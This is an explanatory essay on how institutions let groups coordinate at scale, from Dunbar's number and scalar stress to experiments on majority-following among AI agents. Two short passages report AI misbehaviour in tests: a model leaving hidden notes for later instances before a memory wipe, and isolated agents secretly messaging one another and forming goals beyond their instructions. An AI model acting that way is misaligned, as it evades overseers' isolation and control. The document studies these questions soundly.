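# Institutions and the size of coordinated groups, from small bands to markets and large populations of AI agents

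## What coordination, group goals and institutions are

Coordination means fitting the actions of several agents together so that they produce a joint result. An agent is anything that chooses its own actions, such as a person, a firm or an AI system. A few dozen people who know one another can pursue a common goal by talking. Cities of many millions are too large for that, but they work tolerably well because their inhabitants share institutions such as courts, firms and prices. Economists and philosophers have long studied how such institutions arise and what it takes to run them, and AI researchers have recently begun to study the same questions for large populations of AI agents.

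Food supply shows how group size affects coordination. Lezerini (2024), estimating the needs of very large cities, uses a world average of 675.2 kilograms of food per person a year. At that rate, a camp of 30 people needs about 55 kilograms a day. Its members can agree over breakfast who gathers, who cooks and who fetches water, and if someone skips a turn, the others will complain the same day. A city of 10 million needs about 18,500 tonnes a day, or about 460 truckloads of 40 tonnes each. Much of it comes from people the residents will never meet. Of the 6.9 million tonnes of food that London consumes, an estimated 81% comes from outside the United Kingdom, according to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth.

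Getting food from the field to the plate in a city involves arrangements that the camp does without. The farmer holds a title to the land. The haulier has a contract with the wholesaler, which a court can enforce. Managers assign jobs within the wholesaler's firm. The shop sets a price for each loaf and weighs vegetables on scales that customers rarely check. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, includes ministries, marketing boards, traders and shopkeepers among the players in a city's food supply, all of whom need laws and regulations, formal and informal, to govern their decisions.

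The city also differs from the camp in what its members want. A group goal is an outcome towards which a group's joint behaviour is directed, whether or not each member holds it as a goal. Everyone in the camp wants the camp fed, but hardly anyone in the city works in order to feed the city. The baker wants to sell bread and the driver wants to get home, and the main thing they have in common is a set of rules.

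### Coordination and cooperation

Some joint results require only that people make matching choices. For example, two drivers approaching each other on a narrow road must each keep to one side. In the table, the first number in each cell is driver A's payoff and the second is driver B's.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **A keeps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

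The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) uses the same numbers for two friends choosing a restaurant. Neither driver cares which side they choose as long as they agree, so either can settle it by announcing a side. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains why this works with the idea of a self-committing message, which gives the speaker a reason to carry it out if the listener believes it. If A says "I'm keeping right" and B believes it, B keeps right, and A then does best by keeping right too. A also has no reason to lie.

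Cooperation is harder than coordination because it means acting for a joint benefit when one could gain by not doing so. Farrell and Rabin give the example of a joint enterprise in which two partners each choose how hard to work.

| | B: high effort | B: low effort |
|---|---|---|
| **A: high effort** | 7, 7 | 5, 8 |
| **A: low effort** | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |

A gains a point by slacking whatever B does, getting 8 instead of 7 if B works hard and 6 instead of 5 if B slacks. B faces the same choice, so both slack and get 6, although both could have had 7. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects whom a prosecutor tempts to testify against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to cheat a cooperator (8), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (7), P is the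 punishment for mutual cheating (6), and S is the payoff of the lone cooperator, or "sucker" (5).

Suppose the partners talk first, and A promises high effort. Even if B believes the promise, A does better by breaking it and B does better by slacking. A would want B to believe the promise whether or not A meant to keep it, so B learns nothing from it. For the same reason, the suspects in the story would do no better in a shared cell than in separate ones, unless one could threaten the other.

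Real behaviour doesn't always fit this distinction. Farrell and Rabin point to experiments in which people playing for moderate stakes want to cooperate as long as the other side does, which turns the dilemma back into a coordination problem that talk can help solve. Talk can also fail in pure coordination problems, as when two pedestrians keep stepping the same way to let each other pass. The pedestrians can sort this out given enough time, but two drivers approaching each other at speed don't have that time, and all the drivers in a country could never talk it over together.

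Ordinary trade has the same structure as the dilemma. In the encyclopedia's example, Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each would do best by keeping their own cap and getting the other's. A haulier who has already collected the fee has the same incentive to keep it without delivering the goods. Any market has to solve this problem or avoid it.

### What an institution is

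Most later writers start from the economic historian Douglass North's definition of institutions as "humanly devised constraints that structure political, economic and social interaction" (North 1991, *Institutions*). *Institutions and the Performance of Economies Over Time* (North 2005) lists three components: formal rules, informal norms and the characteristics of their enforcement. In the food trade, a law on weights and measures is a formal rule, and the understanding that a decent greengrocer doesn't hide bruised apples at the bottom of the bag is an informal norm. Enforcement covers who notices a breach, what happens then and how reliably. North warned that a government which changes only the formal rules will get the result it wants only if norms and enforcement fit the change. The warning also applies to anyone who tries to change how a thousand AI agents behave only by writing a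 new rule into their instructions.

An institution can solve the prisoner's dilemma by changing the payoffs, for example by fining low effort in the table above. Slacking gains each partner 1, whatever the other does, so if slackers are certain to be fined, a fine of more than 1 makes high effort the better choice. Inspectors have to be paid, and if they catch only one slacker in ten, the fine has to exceed 10 to have the same effect on partners who weigh it by its probability.

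The camp can do without inspectors for reasons that North set out. Self-interested people usually find it worthwhile to cooperate when they are few, meet repeatedly and know how the others have behaved before. Cooperation is hard to sustain when many people are involved, they meet only once and they have no record of each other's behavior. Villagers can rely on knowing one another when they trade. Merchants trading over long distances first sent relatives with the cargo, then came to rely on standard weights, notaries, consuls and merchant courts. Urban economies need a way to enforce contracts between strangers.

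Four kinds of institution do different parts of this work, and the differences lie in what keeps each one going.

A convention needs the least support. In 1969 the philosopher David Lewis defined it as a regularity that everyone follows, expects others to follow and prefers to follow as long as the others do, where a different regularity would have worked as well (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his analysis in detail). Driving on the right is an example. Critics such as Margaret Gilbert object that Lewis left out the sense that people *ought* to conform, and they may be right about the everyday meaning of the word. But Lewis's narrower definition is more useful for designing rules, because it picks out the ones that hold without enforcement.

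Sanctioned rules are for cases where an agent can gain by breaking the rule. A sanction is a penalty that someone imposes on an agent for breaking a rule, such as a fine, a lost licence or exclusion from the market hall. Many rules are partly sanctioned and partly the kind people would follow anyway. A rough test is to ask what would happen if the punishment stopped. Most drivers would still keep right, but fewer importers would still pay duty.

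In a hierarchy, some agents assign tasks to others and receive their results. North separated institutions, the rules of the game, from organisations, the players. A wholesaling firm is a player in the food market, but its hierarchy is an institution for the people inside it, because it sets the rules for who assigns work and who reports to whom.

A market lets agents pursue their own goals and adjust to one another through exchange and prices. Friedrich Hayek argued that prices carry information that no single participant has. Markets depend heavily on the other kinds of institution. Hadfield and Koh (2025) stress in *An Economy of AI Agents* that even a simple voluntary trade presupposes rules of property and contract. It usually also requires a convention about units of measurement, such as the kilogram.

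### What can grow, and at what price

Both the number of agents in a coordinated group and the group's goal can grow. A goal grows when its scope widens, when it takes longer to reach, or when it has more parts that depend on one another.

A larger group need not have a more complex goal. Hundreds of millions of people keep to the right, which is a very simple joint goal, while a crew of thirty might spend two years building a ship in which every part has to fit the rest. Goals are often hard to achieve because their parts depend on each other. Berry pickers work mostly independently, so twice as many bring home roughly twice the berries, and one picker's idle day loses only that picker's share. Milk, however, has to pass from farm to dairy to cold truck to shop within days, and a failure at any step spoils the work of everyone before it. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently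 of the others, a chain of 10 steps succeeds about 90% of the time and a chain of 100 steps about 37%.

Transaction costs are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and making sure that both sides keep them. Good institutions lower these costs for each exchange, but the total can still rise as an economy grows and specialises, because people make many more exchanges. North cites an estimate that the measurable part of this activity, such as trade, finance and insurance, grew from 25% of US national product in 1870 to 45% in 1970. The specialisation it supported made the country far richer, so the increase is hardly proof of waste. It does suggest that coordination at scale is a large share of the work and should be planned for from the start.

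Brisk trade does not by itself produce better rules. North's example is the suq, the bazaar of North Africa and the Middle East, where up to half of a town's workforce may live by trading. Nobody publishes prices, and weights and measures are only partly standard. Traders make money by knowing more than their customers, so they have little reason to want published prices or standard measures. Having no shared rules at all would be even worse. *Alignment as Institutional Design* (Chai, 2026) imagines a city with no property rights or traffic laws, where every transaction needs a policeman and every dispute a judge, and compares it to training AI systems by correcting their outputs case by case. This thought experiment does not fit North's villages, which keep order with few police or judges, but its point holds for a city.

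Anyone who has to organise a large group needs to know which rules let it add more agents or pursue a larger goal, and what must be given up in return.

### How AI agents differ from people

In current industry usage, an AI agent is a language model that acts with tools over many steps. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Software around the model lets it run code, search the web or send messages. The model reads its instructions and writes a request to use a tool. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, which the model then reads before writing its next request. As an example of the instructions developers have in mind, Hadfield and Koh quote one to make $1 million on a retail web platform from an investment of $100,000.

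The model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Instructions, records of earlier steps and messages from other agents must all fit within it. The agent loses whatever no longer fits, unless the software stores it elsewhere and brings it back. By default, a new session starts with no memory of earlier ones. Hadfield and Koh mention a safety test in which Anthropic's model Claude, anticipating that its memory would be wiped, tried to leave hidden notes for later instances of itself.

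Copies of one model differ from a crowd of people in ways that affect almost every institution. One difference is that copies are cheap to make. An operator with one working agent can start a thousand more for the price of the computing, so someone can decide how large the group will be, perhaps in an afternoon.

Their errors are also correlated. If three human reviewers each miss a fault 10% of the time, independently of one another, a majority will miss it in 2.8% of cases. Three copies with the same individual error rate that always miss the same faults will miss it in 10% of cases, and their unanimity will look reassuring. Törnberg (2026) likewise argues in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* that agreement among agents that share a model may provide little evidence. Hadfield and Koh add that such mistakes do not cancel out across an economy. They cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010,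 in which automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes.

Copies of an AI agent have no lasting identity unless someone gives them one. Törnberg notes that operators can duplicate, replace or reconfigure an agent, which weakens reputation and makes sanctions hard to apply. A fine has little effect on an agent that its operator can delete and restart under another name. Törnberg would therefore hold identifiable people or organisations responsible for what their agents do. Legal identity had to be created for people too. Hadfield and Koh trace it to the growth of trade and cities, and give the example of the Qin state in China, which imposed surnames in the 4th century BCE, partly to collect taxes.

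Some differences between AI agents and people could make institutions less necessary. Designers can in principle build agents with no inclination to shirk. Agents that can read each other's source code can also cooperate only with those whose code shows they will cooperate in return, a check that people cannot make on each other. Theorists have shown that this can sustain cooperation even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. An obstacle to both is that nobody can yet tell what a large language model is pursuing by inspecting it. Törnberg recounts how about 1,200 agents in OpenAI's internal security tests of July 2026, which should have worked in isolation, found a way to exchange messages, divided up tasks and developed shared objectives beyond the ones they had been given. North observed that transacting would take substantial resources even if everyone had the same objective.

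Part of that burden can be calculated from the number of pairs in the group. Each of *n* agents can pair up with *n* − 1 others, but multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice, so there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The table also shows how long each member would be busy if every pair talked for one minute a day.

| Agents | Pairs | Talking time per agent per day |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 9 minutes |
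| 150 | 11,175 | about 2.5 hours |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | nearly 7 days |

The middle row is Dunbar's number, a popular estimate of how many people one person can know well. The camp of 30 has 435 pairs, and the city of 10 million has about 50 trillion. Few jobs require every pair to talk, so these figures are upper limits. But in an unaided group, members only observe and talk to one another, with no assigned roles, formal rules, shared enforcement or prices, so nobody knows in advance which conversations are safe to skip. If all 10,000 agents instead consult one posted price or one written rule, 10,000 readings replace about 50 million conversations, and each AI agent needs room in its context window for one record instead of 9,999 messages.

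## How large a human group can coordinate without formal institutions

Before deciding what institutions a group needs, a designer has to estimate how large the group could grow and still coordinate without them. Anthropologists have estimated this limit for human groups from brain size, quarrels in hunter-gatherer camps, the splitting of religious colonies, and murder rates. Their estimates range from about 6 people to more than 150, mostly because they measured different things.

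### From primate brains to a group of 150

The best-known estimate of how large a human group can coordinate without formal institutions comes from research on monkeys and apes. These animals hold their groups together by grooming one another, and each must track who is allied with whom. The evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar reasoned that a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, lets an animal track more relationships and so live in a larger group.

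Dunbar (1993), in *Co-evolution of neocortex size, group size and language in humans*, used data on 36 genera of primates. For each one he took the mean group size, *N*, and the neocortex ratio, *CR*, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. The best-fitting line was

log *N* = 0.093 + 3.389 log *CR*

and it accounted for 76% of the variation. The human neocortex takes up 1,006.5 of the brain's 1,251.8 cubic centimetres, which gives a ratio of 4.1. The base-10 logarithm of 4.1 is 0.613, so log *N* comes to 2.17 and *N* to about 148. The 95% confidence interval ran from 100 to 231.

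The human neocortex ratio is about 50% higher than that of any other primate, so predicting human group size means extrapolating well beyond the data. Dunbar acknowledged this and called the exercise exploratory. The formula is also sensitive to small changes, since a ratio 10% higher would raise the predicted group size by 38%.

Dunbar then looked for human groups of that size. Hunter-gatherers and small-scale farmers had overnight camps of 30 to 50 people and tribes of 500 to 2,500. Their villages and clans fell in between, at 100 to 200 people, and averaged 148.4 in the nine societies with accurate counts. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because Dunbar was checking whether any level of grouping fitted, and there was a fair chance that one of the three would fall between 100 and 231. Many of the clans also didn't live together. Some gathered only once a year, for a ritual, so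 their members knew one another but didn't have to coordinate every day.

Dunbar also used armies as an example. The company, the smallest independent unit of a modern army, has 100 to 200 soldiers, and he took this as the number who can work together as a team. But a company is a small hierarchy, with a headquarters and three or four platoons, so its size is weak evidence of how many people can coordinate without formal institutions.

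Dunbar also estimated how much time 148 people would need to spend grooming to hold their group together. Among monkeys and apes in stable groups, the percentage of the day spent grooming is roughly 0.287*N* − 0.772, where *N* is group size. A group of 148 would need 42% of the day. Primates can hardly spend more than 20%, which by the same formula limits a group to about 72. Dunbar proposes that language let humans exceed this limit, because people can talk while doing something else, address several listeners at once, and learn from gossip how an absent person behaves.

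### The critics and Dunbar's reply

Weston, De Ruiter and Lyon, in *Dunbar's Number* (2011), accepted that the neocortex matters but denied that it can explain how human groups form and how people manage them. They argued that people use culture to process social information, and gave kinship terminology as an example. Someone who learns that a stranger counts as an uncle knows roughly how to treat him without knowing his history.

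Lindenfors, Wartel and Lind (2021), in *'Dunbar's number' deconstructed*, redid the statistics with more species and with methods that account for similarities between related species. The version closest to Dunbar's original hypothesis predicted an average human group of 69, with a 95% interval from 4 to 292. Other choices of method and brain measure gave averages from 16 to 109, and the widest interval reached 520. In The Conversation, Lind and Lindenfors reported another estimate of 290, with an interval of 226 to 372 that excludes Dunbar's 150. They offered it only as a further sign of how poorly the approach works.

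Dunbar (2021) replied the same month in *Robin Dunbar Explains Why His ‘Number’ Still Counts*, recalling that 150 had seemed low to him at first and that he had then found hunter-gatherer communities of almost exactly that size. He and Susanne Shultz have since blamed many of the conflicting results on conceptual and statistical errors. In November 2025, *Unpacking social complexity* (Dunbar, 2025) answered what Dunbar considers major misunderstandings of the hypothesis.

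Dunbar's number has better evidence behind it than the regression. *Structure and function in human and primate social networks* (2020) collects counts of people's personal contacts, which average about 154: Christmas card lists reach 153.5 people, American wedding guest lists 143.7 and one European set of mobile phone networks 134.3. *Relating size and functionality in human social networks through complexity* (West, Massari and colleagues, including Dunbar, 2020) presents two network models in which information exchange is most efficient at a size of around 150.

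These counts measure how many people one person keeps up with. That is nearly the same as the size of the group in a village, where everyone knows the same 150 people, but not in a city. Dunbar (2012), in *Networking Past and Present*, observes that people who move for university and work collect small sets of friends who never meet one another. Lindenfors and colleagues mention that the Swedish Tax Authority reorganised its offices to stay under 150 people. That limit makes sense only if the staff have no family or friends outside work, because those relationships also count towards each person's 150.

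### Scalar stress

A second line of research looks at how groups make decisions. In *Organizational Structure and Scalar Stress* (1982), the archaeologist Gregory Johnson began with the rapid growth in the number of pairs of people as a group gets larger. He used the term "scalar stress" for the strain that this growth puts on people who have to decide things together.

Johnson drew on experiments in which groups of 2 to about 20 people solved problems. Below six members, decisions improved as groups grew, and groups without a leader sometimes beat groups with one. Leaders emerged most often in groups of six. Above that size, leaderless groups found it harder to agree, and their members were less satisfied with the results. A group of six contains 15 pairs of members, which Johnson suggested is close to the most one person can follow.

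He expected performance to decline gradually above the threshold, not collapse at seven members. In his illustrative curve, performance above the threshold is 15 divided by the number of pairs of members, so a group of 7 performs at 71% of the peak and a group of 10 at 33%. The maximum size of a leaderless group therefore depends on how poor a decision its members will accept.

Egalitarian hunter-gatherers are a puzzle for this theory, because they decide by consensus in camps far larger than six. Johnson looked at the anthropologist Richard Lee's records of serious disputes among the !Kung San of southern Africa, which were mostly over laziness, meat sharing and gift exchange. Camps of 40 to 60 people had three or four such disputes a year, while a camp of 100 to 150 had one about every two weeks, or roughly 7.6 times as many.

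Johnson asked which way of counting the camp best predicts that ratio. Extended families averaged 11.4 people, so a camp of 100 has about 8.7 families and 33.5 pairs of families, while a camp of 40 has about 3.5 families and 4.4 pairs. The larger camp has 7.6 times as many pairs, and this ratio averages 7.4 once the larger camp sizes are included. Counting pairs of individuals gives 6.3, and assuming that disputes rise in proportion to population gives only 2.5. Johnson concluded that the extended family is the unit that matters in a large camp.

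This conclusion rests on only two sizes of camp. The data rule out simple proportion fairly clearly, but 6.3 and 7.4 are too close together to settle whether families or individuals are the right unit. Better support comes from how the !Kung arrange their camps. In the small rainy-season camps, which average 15 people, the units are nuclear families. In the large dry-season camps, the units are extended families, who build their huts side by side. Both kinds of camp have about three units and never more than six. In highland New Guinea, political units range from 180 to 2,400 people but contain about four clans on average.

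Johnson called this a sequential hierarchy. Each family reaches agreement internally, and then the families agree among themselves, without anyone giving orders. He said he didn't know how this works in practice, but he expected it to be slow, because a disagreement between families can reopen the discussion inside each of them. When this arrangement no longer helps, a group splits or acquires leaders who decide for the rest.

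Size alone predicts little about whether a small group can coordinate without formal institutions. Johnson reanalysed figures on the number of types of political official in 24 societies. Across all 24, the largest of which had 20 million people, this number was strongly correlated with population (0.91), but among the ten societies with 50 to 500 people there was no correlation.

### Alberti's threshold of 127

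Archaeologists can usually estimate how many people lived in a village, but seldom how many decision-making units it had. Alberti (2014), in *Modeling Group Size and Scalar Stress by Logistic Regression*, therefore looked for a threshold in the number of people, using data from the Hutterites, an Anabaptist group who farm communally in North America. When a colony grows too large for peer pressure to keep order, the Hutterites split it rather than create a police force.

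Alberti treated colonies about to split as critically stressed and newly formed ones as not, and fitted a curve for the probability *p* that a colony of *n* people is under critical stress:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(18.636 − 0.147*n*))

The probability passes 50% at 127 people, with a confidence interval of 122 to 132, and reaches 99% at 158.

This looks far more precise than Dunbar's estimate in large part because it compares colonies that were splitting with newly formed ones. The colonies averaged about 167 people when they split, and the new ones were about half that size, so almost any method of telling the two apart would draw the line near 125. The 127 therefore doesn't mark the size at which trouble begins. The 158 isn't a ceiling either, since colonies in the data split at anything from 104 to 251 people.

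Hutterite colonies also have some institutions to help them coordinate. The baptised married men vote on major policies and choose a council of five to seven to run the colony. Alberti therefore measured how large a community gets when it has voting, a small council, a shared faith and no police, and by custom splits at around 150 people.

The model did reasonably well on other cases. The Neolithic village of Jiangzhai in China had about 105 people in its early phase, 255 in its middle phase and 71 in its late phase, and its inhabitants built large communal buildings only in the middle phase. But 4 of 20 villages known from ethnography had communal buildings at populations of 75 to 100, where the model predicts almost no stress. Alberti attributes this to poor population estimates.

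### Killings in camps and villages

In *Managing the stresses of group-living in the transition to village life* (2022), Dunbar used violent death as an indicator of stress. His main sample had 25 small societies. Eleven were hunter-gatherers, in camps averaging 10 to 70 people, and fourteen were cultivators, in villages of 15 to 304.

Among the hunter-gatherers, the share of deaths that were violent rose by about 0.77 percentage points for each extra person in the camp. The Ache and the Waorani of South America, both with camps of about 50, lost 43% and 56% of their adults to violence. If the line continued, every death would be violent at a camp size of around 130. Dunbar forced the line through zero, which makes the fit look better than it is. An ordinary line through the same eleven points accounts for about 65% of the variation, which is still a strong relationship.

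The cultivators showed no such rise. Among the Huli of New Guinea, who lived in villages of about 300, 13% of deaths were violent. Dunbar fitted a wavy curve with peaks at about 40 and 195 people, and interprets the peaks as limits that a village can exceed only with new ways of managing conflict. However, the curve uses six coefficients to fit only fourteen societies and isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). The safer conclusion is that larger villages were not reliably more violent.

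Societies with larger villages had more institutions. Dunbar checked for ten kinds, including feasts and dances, informal leaders, men's clubs and marriage rules, and deliberately left out laws and policing. Recognised leaders existed in 9% of the hunter-gatherer societies and in all six of the societies with villages above 150 people. The share with men's clubs rose from 9% to 80%.

This correlation can't show that the institutions reduced killing. Villages that were peaceful for some other reason may have grown large and then acquired clubs and feasts. Farming and settled life also differ from foraging in many ways besides these ten institutions. The death rates include deaths in raids by other communities, which a men's club might well encourage. Some societies also don't fit the pattern. The Tsimane, with 125 people to a village, had only two of the institutions and the lowest rate among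 the cultivators (6%), while the Achuar, with 185, had seven and the highest rate (42%).

In a second dataset, Dunbar again found a straight-line rise among hunter-gatherers, after moving five peoples of the North American Plains into the cultivators' group. These peoples lived in bands of 45 to 70 and had very few homicides, so keeping them among the hunter-gatherers would have weakened the line considerably. He moved them because they gathered in large camps for the annual buffalo hunt and had customs for living in those camps.

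The Blackfoot, one of these Plains peoples, come closest to a natural experiment, because the same people changed their institutions with the size of their camp every year. For most of the year they lived in small bands. For the hunt, more than 1,000 people camped together, the band chiefs formed a council and elected a head chief, and senior warriors acted as police. This is good evidence that larger groups need more organisation, but it doesn't show how many lives the police saved.

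### A limit without conflict

Many people in the camps and villages quarrelled, but Tamás Dávid-Barrett's modelling suggests that group size would be limited even if everyone wanted to cooperate. Willing members still have to synchronise their behaviour, which becomes harder as the group grows. *Processing power limits social group size* (2013), which he wrote with Dunbar, presents computational evidence that this makes living in groups more demanding.

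A simpler model shows how a cost of this kind produces a limit. *A theory of discrete hierarchies as optimal cost-adjusted productivity organisations* gives the output of *N* people as

Π = μ*N*^β − λ*N*²

The first term is what they produce together. The second is the cost of communicating, which grows roughly with the number of pairs. Nobody in the model cheats or shirks. Output is highest at

*N*\* = (μβ / 2λ)^(1/(2 − β))

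Suppose that β is 1, so that each person adds the same amount, and take μ = 300 and λ = 1. The best size is then 150, and at 300 people communication uses up everything the group produces. The figure of 150 depends on these invented values, so the formula explains why there is a limit but not what it is. The formula also shows how much the best size grows when communication takes less effort. Halving λ doubles it to 300. If people make one another more productive, with β at 1.5, halving λ quadruples the best size.

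Several of the practices described above reduce the time and effort needed to coordinate. Talking reaches more people at once than grooming does. Nested families reduce the number of parties who have to agree. A leader spares the others many conversations, though they then have to accept the leader's decisions.

Ritual probably also helps. Johnson pointed out that dress and ornament show who belongs to which subgroup without anyone having to ask, and that a ceremony settles in advance how people will behave. In central Brazil, politically egalitarian peoples gathered for the rainy season in villages of up to 1,400 people, with age sets, men's societies, formal friendships and almost continuous ceremonies. They had no police or courts, but their many assigned roles helped them coordinate. Feasting and dancing also make people fonder of one another, which helps with quarrels but wouldn't help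 a group that already gets on and has too much to discuss.

### What a designer can use

How large a group can coordinate without formal institutions depends first on its task. Dunbar found that conversations in a university refectory tended to split at about four people. Leaderless groups that need consensus start to struggle at about six members. He also reports that business networks of people in the same line of work acquire a formal management structure once they pass about 40 members. A designer should therefore decide what the group has to do together, and how well, before asking how many members it can have.

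How large a group can coordinate also depends on its rules. Suppose that 36 agents must all agree on a plan. If every pair has to compare views, they need 630 comparisons. If they first agree in six groups of six, and one delegate from each group then meets the other five, they need 6 × 15 + 15 = 105, which is five-sixths fewer. But a delegate may misreport the group's view, and an objection at the delegates' meeting can force all six groups to start again.

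Researchers can measure a critical group size for language models directly. There is no particular reason to expect it to be 150, since AI agents have neither a neocortex nor a human upbringing. The human studies are more useful as a guide to what to record as a group grows: how often it fails to agree, how long agreement takes, how many disputes need settling, and how many separate units take part in each decision.

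## How large a group of AI agents can coordinate unaided

An experimenter can run the same group of AI agents again with twice as many members and nothing else changed, which no anthropologist could do with a village. The experimenter picks one task and one model and removes assigned roles, formal rules and shared enforcement. They then run the task at several group sizes and plot the share of runs that succeed at each size. The coordination capacity for that task is the size of the largest group that still reaches the success rate a job requires.

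Each group size needs many runs. If about half of 25 runs succeed, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 68%. Testing a lone agent with all the information shows how much harder the task itself becomes as the group grows, and running a simple program that plays perfectly shows whether success is still possible.

### Following the majority

The best-known measurement of this kind uses one of the simplest possible tasks. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) split a group evenly between two opinions with meaningless names, such as "k" and "z". At each step, their software picks one agent at random, shows it a list of every other agent's current opinion, and asks it which opinion to support. The agent has no memory and doesn't see its own previous choice. They don't ask it to agree with the others. The software keeps swapping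 the two names because models favour some names over others. For example, they strongly prefer "yes" to "no".

Groups of 50 agents running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while those running GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did. A group of 150 agents running Llama 3 70B couldn't agree either. The experimenters divided it by opinion and let each part try again. The parts kept splitting until they were small enough to agree, much as Hutterite colonies split when they grow too large.

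To explain these results, De Marzo and colleagues measured how an agent responds to a majority of a given size. If *N*₊ agents hold the first opinion and *N*₋ hold the second, the average opinion is

*m* = (*N*₊ − *N*₋) / *N*

An even split gives *m* = 0, a 60–40 split gives 0.2, and unanimity for the first opinion gives 1. The probability that the next agent picks the first opinion follows an S-shaped curve:

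*P*(*m*) = ½[tanh(*βm*) + 1]

The function tanh runs from −1 to 1, so *P* runs from 0 to 1. This curve fitted all ten models except GPT-3.5 Turbo. *β*, which the paper calls the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority. At *β* = 0 every agent is equally likely to choose either option, and at a very high *β* every agent joins the larger side, however small its lead.

A majority can last only if *β* is above 1. If a group is split 60–40 and *β* = 0.5, the larger side gets 55% of the next answers, so its lead shrinks. With *β* = 1 it gets just under 60%, so its lead shrinks very slowly. With *β* = 2.2 it gets 71%, then 86% in the next round, and the group settles at nearly 99%. When the lead is small, tanh(*βm*) is close to *βm*, so each round of answers multiplies the lead by about *β*. Physicists use the same equation for a simple magnet, in which each atom tends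 to line up with the average of all the others.

### The threshold for full agreement

Nearly 99% is still short of everyone. Suppose that all *N* agents agree and the software asks one of them again. The chance that it picks the other opinion is

1 − *P*(1) = 1 / (1 + e^(2*β*)) ≈ e^(−2*β*)

Across the whole group, the expected number of dissenters is therefore about *N*·e^(−2*β*). Full agreement is within easy reach while this number is below one. Setting it equal to one gives the threshold:

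*N* = e^(2*β*), or *β* = ½ ln *N*

A model with *β* = 2.2 can keep about 80 agents unanimous, since e^4.4 is 81, and one with *β* = 3.45 can keep about 1,000 unanimous. The group size grows exponentially with *β*, so a model that follows the majority about one and a half times as strongly can keep a group twelve times as large unanimous.

Unanimity quickly becomes very unlikely as a group grows beyond the threshold. If agents dissent independently, the chance of finding no dissenter at a given moment is roughly e raised to minus the expected number of dissenters. With *β* fixed at 2.2, that chance is about 37% for 80 agents, 0.7% for 400 and 0.005% for 800. This is why the time to reach full agreement grows exponentially with group size above the threshold, but only logarithmically below it.

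De Marzo and colleagues derive the threshold differently, by asking when random fluctuations in the average opinion are large enough to carry the group the last step to unanimity. The exact solution to their condition is *β* = ½ ln(2*N*), but they drop the 2. Keeping it would halve every critical size, so these figures are accurate only to within a factor of about two.

In most of the models tested, *β* also fell as the list of opinions grew longer. The critical group size, where the falling *β* meets the rising threshold, was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. Critical size rose roughly exponentially with a model's score on a standard test of knowledge, and the best models passed Dunbar's number, which the paper puts at about 200 for humans. But Dunbar was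 counting personal relationships, and people can agree on one of two letters in far larger groups.

The critical sizes above apply to tasks that a single dissenter can spoil, but few tasks require every agent to agree. If 95% agreement on average is enough, a *β* of about 1.64 suffices for a group of any size.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Those models date from 2023 and 2024. In *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, Itkin (2026) repeated the measurement on six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Itkin defined the limit as the group size at which *β* falls to 1 and a majority can no longer sustain itself. This is a much easier test than unanimity, and it gives much larger limits.

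| Model | Limit for full agreement (De Marzo and colleagues) | Limit for any stable majority (Itkin) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B (Itkin: Llama 3.3 70B) | about 30 | about 1,600 |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | about 900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | about 1,600 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | above 1,000 | not tested |
| DeepSeek-chat | not tested | none found |
| GLM-5.2 | not tested | none found |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not tested | none found |

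Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 identified the majority perfectly, however long the list, so this task no longer has a size limit for models like these. DeepSeek-chat's *β* stayed at about 1.9, so its "none found" needs more careful interpretation. By the formulas above, about 97% of its agents would settle on the same side in a group of any size, but unanimity would become unlikely beyond about 45 agents. In a group of 10,000, about 270 would be dissenting at any moment.

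Itkin also tested why *β* falls in the older models. All of them recognised a 75–25 majority in a list of any length, and failed only when the majority was narrow. The decline disappeared when Itkin added the vote count to GPT-4o's prompt. This seems to contradict De Marzo and colleagues, who had ruled out poor counting as the cause. In their test, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly named the most common letter in a closely balanced list of 501 letters 80% of the time, more often than GPT-4o, even though it was very poor at following a majority. But Itkin also found no decline when GPT-4o only had to say which opinion was more common. The two sets of results are consistent if the older models can count well enough when asked to, but count badly when asked which opinion they want to support. If so, showing them the vote count would let a much larger group of them agree.

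A further test used choices that models care about. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, ran nine newer models on 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political, and added a term *h* to the curve for the model's own leaning:

*P*(*m*) = ½{tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

For Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini, *β* held steady or rose slightly as group size increased from 20 to 500 agents, while the influence of each model's own leaning tended to shrink.

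### What agreement is worth

A critic can accept all these measurements and still say that they have little to do with coordination towards a goal. The agents have nothing to achieve, and neither letter is better than the other. A one-line program that outputs the more common letter would have no critical size, but that wouldn't make it able to run a project. The task resembles two drivers choosing a side of the road, except that these agents gain nothing by matching.

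I think the critic is right about goals, but the task is still a fair model of some real decisions. For example, a thousand coding agents need to use the same date format, and it hardly matters which one. Agents can settle such conventions among themselves, and the measurements show that even large groups can do this.

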